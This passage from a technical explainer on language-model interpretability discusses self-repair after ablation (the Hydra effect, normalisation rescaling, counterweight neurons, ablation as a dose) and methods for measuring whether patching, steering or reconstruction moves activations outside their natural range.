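Head A has a direct effect of 2.0 on the token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Head B offsets 0.8 of the loss by adding more to the logit, and the MLP offsets 0.6 by subtracting less from it. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect, which here is $-0.6-(-2.0)=1.4$.

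Path patching can measure how much of an effect travels along a particular route. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, but a path patch, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, affects only one chosen target. When an attention head is patched, targeting the final output measures the head's direct effect, and targeting a later MLP measures how much of the head's influence passes through that MLP.

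### The Hydra effect

An ablation removes a component's direct effect and may also disrupt later components that rely on it, so its total effect might be expected to be at least as large as the direct effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and followed these steps:

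1. Run the prompt normally and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP sublayer on the logit of the model's top token.
2. Replace one sublayer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt.
3. Run the rest of the model and record the direct effects again.
4. Repeat the replacement with 15 alternative prompts and average the results.

McGrath and colleagues had to average over replacements because single replacements gave very different results. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

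Late MLPs also contributed to the compensation. Many of them normally lower the score of the model's top token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated, these MLPs lowered the token's score less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the example with head A.

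When the attention layer at layer 23 was ablated, its direct effect linearly predicted 92% of the variance in later compensation across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss later layers restored. The slope was below one for every layer after layer 13, so compensation was incomplete on average. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs that erased less, so the image of new heads growing to replace a lost one fits the layer 18 example better.

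McGrath and colleagues use a small model to separate the two mechanisms. Let the output be $y=x+f$, where $x$ is what a component writes and $f$ is how later layers respond. Suppose $x=3$ in the intact model and an ablation sets it to 0.

- With erasure, $f=-x$, so $y$ is 0 both before and after the ablation.
- With replacement by a backup, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and 3 once $x$ is missing, so $y$ is 3 both before and after.

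Ablating a component has zero total effect both when later layers normally erase its output and when a backup in those layers takes over after the ablation. With erasure, the component never had any net influence on the model's output, whereas with a backup it normally supplies the whole answer.

Researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused them, since it encourages redundancy. Self-repair also occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, although it might still strengthen self-repair in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would encourage the same kind of redundancy.

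### Self-repair of single heads

The Hydra experiments ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using one million tokens of the Pile for Pythia 1B and several other models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda often analyzed only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

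Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect was not clearly related to the change in the logit. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct individual measurements.

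Heads in the last layer of Pythia also showed self-repair. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP reads the output of these heads, and only the final normalisation could have compensated for their ablation.

### Repair through the final normalisation

As noted earlier, ablating a head can shorten the final residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Let $S$ be the normalisation factor in the intact run and $S'$ the factor after the ablation. For a head in the last layer of Pythia, the change in a token's logit is

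$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.05. The logit changes by $0.5-1.05=-0.55$, so self-repair, as defined above, is $1-0.55=0.45$.

Whether this counts as repair depends on the measure. If a rival token had a logit of 9 and received nothing from the head, both tokens now have a logit of $9\times1.05=9.45$. The logit difference has fallen from 1 to 0, a drop equal to the head's full direct effect. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can change the model's confidence but not which token ranks highest.

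For one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the ratio $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on about 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda chose these two heads because they show the effect clearly. In one head of GPT-2 small, all three ablation methods changed the normalisation by similar amounts.

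Across models, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda say this figure is better read as a sign that the mechanism exists than as a precise measurement. They looked only at the top 2% of tokens and clipped each share to between 0% and 100%, because the raw shares were sometimes extreme. With this clipping, the average would also be 30% if rescaling restored more than the whole direct effect on three tokens out of ten and nothing on the other seven. They acknowledge that their figure may partly reflect such a pattern.

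The reported 30% is calculated as a share of the direct effect, though in places the paper describes it as a share of self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, rescaling that restored 0.15 would account for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

### Neurons that oppose a head

MLP erasure produces self-repair when an ablation removes the signal that a later neuron was counteracting. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the experimenter records self-repair of $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

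One study ablated an attention head in Pythia 160M and looked in the final MLP, one layer later, for neurons that compensated by suppressing the correct token less. On most of the tokens the study selected, the neuron that compensated the most had lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The final MLP as a whole usually raised that logit, so only individual neurons showed this opposition.

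A few neurons can account for a large share of the repair. In Llama 7B, the top repairing neuron out of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The top repairing neurons differed between prompts. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

Picking the strongest neuron separately for each token makes the repair look more concentrated than it is, because the largest of thousands of fluctuating values tends to be large. Rushing and Nanda estimate that roughly 40% of the final layer's neurons change by amounts that aren't negligible in total, and many of these changes cancel out.

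They also suggest a broader explanation, based on the idea of iterative inference described earlier. If several heads can do the same job, an early head may do it and leave a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. In support of this, they added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium to the head's own input, and the more they added, the more the head's direct effect fell. However, they observed informally that some kinds of head, including those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired at all, so this explanation probably covers only some cases.

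### Ablation as a dose

Comparing an intact model with an ablated one tests only two intervention sizes, too few to tell whether a component switches on as a backup or responds in proportion to the missing signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the size of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components responsible for self-repair already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

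In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner from the opposite class that differs only in the fact it asserts. They studied chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner prompt removed 53–57% of the effect they measured on the verdict.

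If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on the partner, let $m=(a+a')/2$ be the midpoint and $\Delta=a'-a$ the contrast. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is +1 for the intact activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the partner's activation. If the clean value is 3 and the partner value is 1, then $m=2$ and $\Delta=-2$, so zero ablation gives a dose of $\lambda(0)=2(2-0)/(-2)=-2$. This pushes the activation past the value for the opposite class instead of removing the signal about truth.

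The same replacement can give a very different dose on another prompt, as this table of invented values shows.

| Replacement | Clean 3, partner 1 | Clean 1, partner 3 | Clean 2.2, partner 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dataset mean of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 | −10 |
| Value of 3 from another prompt | +1 | −1 | +5 |

Zero ablation reverses the signal in the first column and exaggerates it in the second. Resampling a value of 3 leaves the first prompt unchanged and reverses the second. In the third column, the two classes are so close together that an ordinary replacement is extreme relative to the gap between them. Mean ablation is neutral in all three columns only because every midpoint equals the dataset mean, which may not be true of real pairs.

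### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or other single direction $r$ supports the verdict at each dose. They held the core at dose $\lambda$ and replaced $r$'s activation with its value on the partner prompt at the matching dose. The contribution $E_r$ is the resulting fall in the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones. This is a total effect, because everything after $r$ recomputes.

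They found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a "counterweight", which opposes the core's signal, and positive for a "relay", which passes it on. Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-1.5$. The contribution is −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint, where the dose is 0, and 2.0 at full reversal. An ablation that gave a dose of 0 would therefore raise the contribution by 1.5, which could look like $r$ activating to repair the damage even though its slope had not changed.

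One neuron in Gemma behaved similarly. Its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, rose from about −2.1 in the intact model to 1.1 at full reversal.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 as following the law, but their test detects a slope and doesn't measure how straight the line is. They gave better evidence of straightness by fitting each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

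The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves could have predicted them well too. Most smooth functions look fairly straight over a small enough range, and changing one or two neurons may be a small change to the stream. The negative slopes are more informative, because smoothness alone doesn't explain why most of these directions oppose the core. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components.

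The law applies only where $|\lambda|\le1$. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. This limit matters for a theory of ablation because standard ablations often fall outside that range. For example, the zero ablation in the first column of the table has a dose of −2, where the law doesn't reliably predict the response.

The main evidence also comes from one task and one token position, where the model outputs its verdict. In a smaller test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the law, all of them counterweights. This makes the account more plausible for the heads in which researchers first noticed self-repair, but it is untested on longer generated text.

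### Two estimates of the role of normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether rescaling could explain their results. They audited one counterweight neuron in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using 50 pairs of prompts per model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in a neuron's contribution at an extreme dose of −7, and at most 0.6% at full reversal. Half of the measurements had the wrong sign for rescaling to explain them. All three neurons' contributions also changed from negative to positive, which rescaling can't cause.

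These figures and the earlier estimate of 30% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda included the effect of rescaling on the token's entire logit, while Ahmad and colleagues considered its effect on one neuron's contribution. If an ablation scales everything up by 5%, a logit of 10 gains 0.5, but a contribution of −1.4 changes by only −0.07. The denominators also differ, because one estimate divides by a head's direct effect and the other by the change in a later neuron's contribution.

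The interventions also differ, so both estimates could be right. Deleting a component that points along the stream tends to shorten the stream, but swapping an activation for its partner's value needn't. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, larger doses lengthened the stream and so scaled contributions down. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletion and say that their audit doesn't apply to deletion.

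### How skipping a layer changes later writes

Direct effects show how later components change one token's score. To see how their whole writes change, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time. If $h_l$ is the stream in the intact run and $\bar h_l$ the stream after the skip, the relative change in a later layer's write is

$$\frac{\lVert(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}.$$

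A value of 0 means the later layer writes exactly what it wrote before, and a value of 1 means the change in its write is as large as the original write. The maximum was taken over all positions in ten maths problems from GSM8K, because a later layer might depend on the skipped layer only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream, much more than skipping one in the second half did. Layers in the two halves were still about equally important for the model's output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the second half are important for the current prediction but depend little on one another.

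Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers at every position up to a chosen one and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. If these layers computed intermediate results that the model needed later in its answer, skipping them should have affected later positions. The researchers infer that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

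One study tested whether harder problems use more of the network's depth by calculating the average depth of the layers that influenced later positions, weighted by influence. This average did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in questions that link several facts. A linear map from a smaller Qwen 2.5 model to a larger one worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

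The maximum should detect even rare dependence between layers, so the low values in the second half are fairly persuasive evidence that those layers depend little on one another. However, the low values may partly reflect the large norm of the residual stream. Most layers in the second half add a vector that is small relative to the stream, so skipping one barely changes the direction of the normalised vector that the next layer receives. The outputs of later layers would then change little even if those layers depended on the stream in complicated ways.

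Other models don't always show the same pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied this measure to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. Skipping early layers usually changed later layers more than skipping late ones did, but in ESM3, skipping layers in the first half also had relatively small effects. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths, and these models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture doesn't prevent a model from using its depth this way.

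The weak dependence between late layers may be compatible with the strong compensation at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, partly because the two were measured differently. A later layer's write can change by a small fraction of its length and still restore much of a token's logit if the change points along that token's output vector. The experiments also used different models and interventions, so they don't show how much compensation occurs in the second half of Llama.

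### Interactions that grow with the size of a patch

A component's effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing, even when no identifiable backup takes over. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence by patching between a clean prompt $c$ and an altered prompt $a$. Let $Y(r,m)$ be the output when the component takes its value from prompt $m$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$. Noising and denoising then give

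$$N=Y(c,c)-Y(c,a),\qquad D=Y(a,c)-Y(a,a).$$

The interaction is $I=N-D$, where $N$ is the effect of noising the component and $D$ is the effect of denoising it. Suppose the output is the component's value multiplied by a value from the rest of the model. On the clean prompt, the component's value is 2 and the other value is 3. On the altered prompt, both are 1. Noising the component lowers the output from 6 to 3, so $N=3$. Denoising it raises the output from 1 to 2, so $D=1$, and the interaction is 2. If the output were the sum of the two values, both effects would be 1 and the interaction would be zero.

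Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component's output, the distance between the two prompts in the rest of the stream, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. If the later computation is affine over the relevant range, its curvature is zero and so is the interaction. When they moved the output of each of six heads in GPT-2 small from its clean value towards its altered one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

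A small ablation effect can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 9 of layer 9 copies the correct name in the indirect-object task. Inserting its clean output into a run with three unrelated names (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, which ranked first among 144 heads. Replacing its output in a clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The interaction of −2.281 accounts for the gap between the two effects.

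Compensation would produce a negative interaction, but the interaction alone doesn't identify the components responsible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested four backup heads that behave like the main name-copying heads. Ablating the main heads made almost no difference to the effect of three of these backup heads. Another head, which normally lowers the score of the correct name, raised it when the main heads were ablated, as would a head that counterbalances them.

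Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. Ablating the 26 heads of the published indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated. Adding up the effects of separate ablations would not have shown this reversal.

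The choice of prompts can make interactions small. On a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can hide heads whose whole contribution depends on the rest of the circuit.

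The affine law describes a similar dependence between two specific components, the core and a later direction. If their effects were additive, the slope $\gamma_r$ would be zero. A nonzero slope means that the direction's contribution depends on the core's state, and this dependence grows in proportion to the dose over the range where the law holds.

### Reading a small ablation effect

A small total effect shows that the model can produce nearly the same output without the component's original write, which may be enough for someone who wants to delete the component. But the intact model may still use the component, because the output may depend on different computation after the ablation.

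Self-repair can also change how components appear to rank in importance. A head with a direct effect of 1.0 and 70% repair has a total effect of 0.3, so it ranks below an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.4. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is often tolerable in circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stay near the top even after partial repair. The risk of misranking is greatest for components near the cut-off and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

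Several checks can help explain a small effect.

| Possible reason | Useful check |
|---|---|
| Later components compensate | Compare the total effect with the direct effect, and record which later contributions change |
| The final normalisation rescales the logits | Hold the normalisation factor at its intact value, or use the logit difference |
| Another component supplies the same information | Ablate the two together, or compare noising with denoising |
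| The component helps on some prompts and harms on others | Examine the effects on individual prompts |
| The replacement value is close to the original | Calculate the dose if matched prompts are available, and try other values |
| The component does little on this task | Look for small effects in all of these checks |

The direct effect doesn't measure a component's importance either. An early head may have almost no direct effect because later components use its output to produce the answer, while a late head may have a large direct effect that a neuron always cancels. Holding the outputs of later components at their intact values stops them from compensating for the ablation, but it also combines those outputs with an ablated stream that would not have produced them, so the resulting activations may be off-distribution.

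## Measuring how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range

Every intervention changes some activations, so a change alone doesn't show that an activation is off-distribution. To show that, a researcher has to compare the ablated or patched activation with those the unmodified model produces on ordinary inputs. Nobody knows the exact limits of this natural range, so researchers estimate them from a sample of recorded activations.

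### The basic procedure

A sound check has five steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on prompts from the reference distribution and record its activations, keeping layers and kinds of token position separate.
2. Hold out some of the prompts. Split the data by prompt rather than by token, because tokens from the same text share context, and a held-out token from a familiar text would look more typical than it should.
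3. Fit the measure to the remaining activations, for instance by estimating their mean and covariance.
4. Apply the intervention to the held-out prompts, and score both the original and the altered activations.
5. Compare the two sets of scores.

An altered activation's distance should be compared with the scores of held-out natural activations. A distance of 66 is unremarkable if those scores fall between 60 and 70, but extreme if they fall between 5 and 10. One simple summary is the share of altered activations that score outside the middle 90% of the held-out scores, which should be about 10% if the intervention keeps activations in their natural range. This share includes unusually low scores as well as high ones because some ablations move activations unusually close to the average.

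An intervention can move an activation a long way from its original value without taking it outside the natural range. For example, replacing the stream at "France" with the stream at "Italy" may move it far, but the model often produces the new value. A much smaller move can leave the natural range if natural activations barely vary in that direction.

### Measuring at the site and at later layers

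At the site of the intervention, the researcher knows exactly what changed, and later layers haven't yet hidden or amplified the change. But scoring only one component's output can be misleading. A resampled output, for example, scores as natural even if its sum with the rest of the stream is off-distribution. It therefore helps to also score the stream after the addition.

Measurements at later layers show how the shift changes after the intervention. Self-repair may shrink it, and a nonlinear layer may enlarge it. Normalisation removes changes in the stream's length before the next sublayer, so it is worth scoring both the raw stream and its normalised version.

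Later activations are also harder to interpret, because a successful intervention should change them. If a patch changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, the later residual stream should resemble the stream on prompts whose answer is Rome. Those prompts are a better reference than the original run, because comparison with the original run would make any successful patch look like a large disturbance.

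### The measures and their blind spots

In the table, $h$ is an original activation, $h'$ the altered one, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are recorded natural activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the recorded activations vary most, and the columns of $U$ are the directions the researcher keeps.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
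|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | $\lVert h'\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ | Any change of direction |
| Cosine similarity | $h\cdot h'/(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert)$ | Changes of length, and small but abnormal changes of direction |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\sqrt{(h'-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h'-\mu)}$ | Gaps between clusters, curved shapes, and values too close to the mean |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\min_i\lVert h'-x_i\rVert$ | Moves in a direction where natural activations barely vary |
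| PCA residual | $\lVert(I-UU^\top)(h'-\mu)\rVert$ | Extreme values along the directions that PCA keeps |
| Local PCA residual | The same, with a plane fitted around a nearby $x_i$ | Moves along that plane, however far |
| Local linear reconstruction | $\min_w\lVert h'-\sum_j w_jx_j\rVert$ over nearby $x_j$, with $\sum_j w_j=1$ | Points beyond the neighbours, on a line through them |
| Kernel density | Negative log of a density smoothed over the $x_i$ | Values too close to the mean |
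| Earth mover's distance | Least average distance needed to move one set of activations onto another | Ordinary activations on the wrong prompts |
| Score from a generative model | For example, how much the model changes $h'$ when it removes noise | Anything the generative model ignores, such as the prompt |

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define several of these measures and apply them to altered activations. Their local PCA keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variance among an activation's neighbours. Their formula takes the smallest residual over the reference points, so a distant point can give a low score if its plane passes close to $h'$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, kernel density tends to behave like nearest-neighbour distance, because the closest recorded activation contributes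 nearly all of the estimated density.

An example with a two-coordinate stream shows how much the measures can differ. In this example, natural activations have a mean of $(100, 0)$, a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and no correlation. An intervention adds 5 to one coordinate of an activation at the mean.

| Measure | Add 5 to the first coordinate | Add 5 to the second coordinate |
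|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance moved | 5 | 5 |
| Norm ratio | 1.05 | 1.001 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 | 5 |
| Residual after PCA keeps one direction | 0 | 5 |

Adding 5 to the first coordinate moves the activation by half a standard deviation, and if the distribution is Gaussian, 88% of natural activations lie further than that from the mean. Adding 5 to the second coordinate moves it by five standard deviations, and only about four in a million natural activations lie further out. The norm ratio wrongly rates the first shift as more extreme, and the cosine barely changes under the second. The PCA residual detects the second shift, but it is zero for any shift along the first coordinate, even one of 500. A PCA residual therefore works best alongside a Mahalanobis distance within the directions that PCA keeps.

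Earth mover's distance compares two sets of activations, rather than scoring a single activation. Suppose a component writes 0 on prompt A and 10 on prompt B. If an intervention swaps these writes, each changes by 10, but the set still contains one 0 and one 10, so the earth mover's distance is zero. Mean ablation writes 5 on both prompts, and the distance is 5. The measure can therefore detect that an intervention has reduced natural variation, but not that each prompt has received another prompt's value. It also averages over the set, so a few extreme activations can have little effect on the result when most are ordinary.

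### Why an average activation can look natural

The mean has a Mahalanobis distance of exactly zero, which looks like a perfect score. In a space with many dimensions, though, hardly any natural activation is close to the mean. The squared distance of a Gaussian activation is a sum of one squared standardised value per dimension. Each has an average of 1, so in $d$ dimensions

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big]=d,$$

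and typical distances are close to $\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 64, and 90% of natural activations lie between about 62.8 and 65.2. A mean-ablated output therefore gets a score that no real output comes near, but a test that flags only large distances would pass it.

The mean also scores better than real activations on other measures. A Gaussian density is highest at the mean. After rescaling so that every direction has a variance of 1, two independent natural activations are usually about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, but the mean is only about $\sqrt d$ from each of them. The mean will therefore have a smaller nearest-neighbour distance than a real activation, unless the sample is dense enough to contain close neighbours. The same pattern appears with cosine similarity. If natural activations consist of a large shared vector plus independent, perpendicular deviations of equal length,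 and two of them have a cosine of $c$, the mean has a cosine of about $\sqrt c$ with each, which is higher.

Zero ablation can also pass a test that flags only large distances. The distance of a zero output is $\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$, which may be well below $\sqrt d$ if the component's mean output is small compared with its variation. Flagging unusually small distances as well catches these cases. So does comparing the variance of the ablated and natural outputs, since a constant has zero variance. Neither check shows whether later layers mishandle the constant.

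Real activations aren't Gaussian, and their effective number of dimensions can be far below the width of the residual stream. The $\sqrt d$ figure is useful for spotting an implausible threshold, but the actual range should come from held-out activations.

### Fixed cut-offs and percentiles

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library for examining reward models, which score a language model's responses and guide its training. The library can fit a Gaussian to each component's outputs on clean runs. It then flags any patched output whose Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian exceeds a threshold (2 by default).

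A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, where it flags about one natural value in twenty. The table shows how this fraction changes with the number of dimensions for a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance.

| Dimensions | Typical distance ($\sqrt d$) | Natural activations above 2 | 95th percentile of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 13.5% | 2.45 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.28 |
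| 100 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 11.2 |
| 4,096 | 64 | Nearly 100% | 65.2 |

The Skywork model in Nadaf's experiments has a width of 4,096. At that width, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every natural output if the Gaussian fitted well. The outputs most likely to go unflagged would be those abnormally close to the average, such as mean-ablated ones. The library then sorts flagged patches into harmless and pernicious by the size of their effect, so if it flags everything, the distance doesn't affect the result.

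Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use a percentile instead. Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a chosen vector $v$ to the stream to encourage some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't, and take $v$ as the difference between the two average activations. PCA then reduces both sets to fewer dimensions, and the Mahalanobis distance to the set with the behaviour limits the strength of the steering:

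$$\alpha=\max\{a: D(h+av)\le\epsilon\}.$$

The cut-off $\epsilon$ is the 95th percentile of the distance distribution, so it grows automatically with the number of dimensions. Suppose $\epsilon=5$ and an activation is already three standard deviations from the mean in a direction unrelated to $v$. Steering can then move it at most four standard deviations from the mean along $v$, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. If no value of $\alpha$ brings the activation inside the cut-off, the method uses the one that brings it closest, so "in-distribution" steering can still leave an activation outside the cut-off.

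Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with fixed-strength steering and with a method that sets the strength from a linear probe. On open-ended prompts meant to change refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe-based method produced text with a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering and 5.0 for a fixed strength of 1. Averaged over three open-ended tasks in the same model, In-Distribution Steering scored 0.64 on a measure of how many unwanted answers it corrected, compared with 0.33 for the fixed strength. The distance limit may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also steers only at layers where $v$ separates the two sets of prompts well.

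In tests on Gemma 2 2B, steering was best and most stable when PCA kept between 30% and 42% of the variance, and the main experiments kept 40%. Vogels and colleagues explain that distances and density estimates become unreliable in high dimensions. A slightly looser distance cut-off also improved steering a little. These settings may not be the best ones for detecting unfamiliar activations, though. The check can't detect a shift in any direction that PCA discards. In the two-coordinate example, PCA would keep only the first coordinate, so the shift of five standard deviations along the second would score zero.

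### Coordinate patching leaves most shapes

Activation patching often replaces some coordinates of an activation, such as a few neurons, with their values on another prompt. Each value is natural, but the combination may not be. Grant and colleagues prove this for a class of activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take a source activation $c+(r,0)$ and a target activation $c+(0,r)$, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives

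$$\hat h=c+(r,r),\qquad \lVert\hat h-c\rVert=\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2,$$

which is about 41% further from the centre than any natural activation in the class.

More generally, a set of activations that patching can never leave must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. Any such combination can be reached from an activation in the set by patching in one coordinate at a time, and each patch stays in the set. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues conclude that patching will eventually leave a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box.

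The proof shows that some pair of activations gives an off-distribution result, but not how often this happens. If both activations are drawn uniformly from the disc, only about 9.5% of patches land outside it. If natural activations lie only on the disc's rim, almost every patch leaves the rim, half landing outside the disc and half inside. The distribution of real activations has no sharp edge, so patches become less typical gradually.

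A coordinate patch copies only some of the differences between the source and target activations, so it can't move the target further than the distance between them. If matched prompts give similar activations, the patched activation is therefore close to both, but even a small move can be abnormal in a direction where activations normally vary little.

### Measurements of three intervention methods

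Grant and colleagues then measured three common interventions on language models.

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and averaged the distance over all the model's layers.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They tested 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
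- Boundless distributed alignment search learns a rotation of activation space, then swaps part of the rotated vector with the same part from another prompt. They tested 1,000 activations in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

Each altered activation had a natural counterpart that the intervention was meant to imitate. For a reconstruction, this was the original activation. For a swap, it was an activation from an input that had the new combination of properties. Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations, and used the distance between two sets of natural activations as the baseline. The distance for altered activations exceeded the baseline for all three methods.

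The baseline matters because two finite samples from the same distribution never match perfectly. Without it, any positive distance could look like evidence of a shift. Since the three methods can achieve high accuracy on the behaviour they target, the result shows that natural-looking behaviour doesn't guarantee natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or the findings based on them.

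They also plotted the activations along two principal components, a common way to check for a shift by eye. For mean-difference patching, they chose layer 10 because it had the smallest difference in earth mover's distance, but they note that this distance didn't necessarily match how separate the points looked in the plots. A plot of two directions can miss a shift in thousands of others, so it works best as an illustration of a numerical comparison.

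### A generative model of activations

Mahalanobis distance assumes that the natural range is an ellipsoid, and local PCA assumes that it is flat over short distances. A generative model can learn a more complicated shape from data. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, called a Generative Latent Prior, trained on one billion residual-stream activations from web text. The activations came from a middle layer of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, at every token position except the beginning-of-sequence token.

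The prior is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. In training, Luo and colleagues mixed each natural activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and trained a network to predict $\varepsilon-z_0$ from $z_t$ and $t$. Following these predictions from $t=1$ back to $t=0$ turns random noise into a new activation. The network is a stack of MLPs that processes one token's activation at a time. Its training loss fell smoothly with computation, and the gap to its estimated floor halved with each 60-fold increase.

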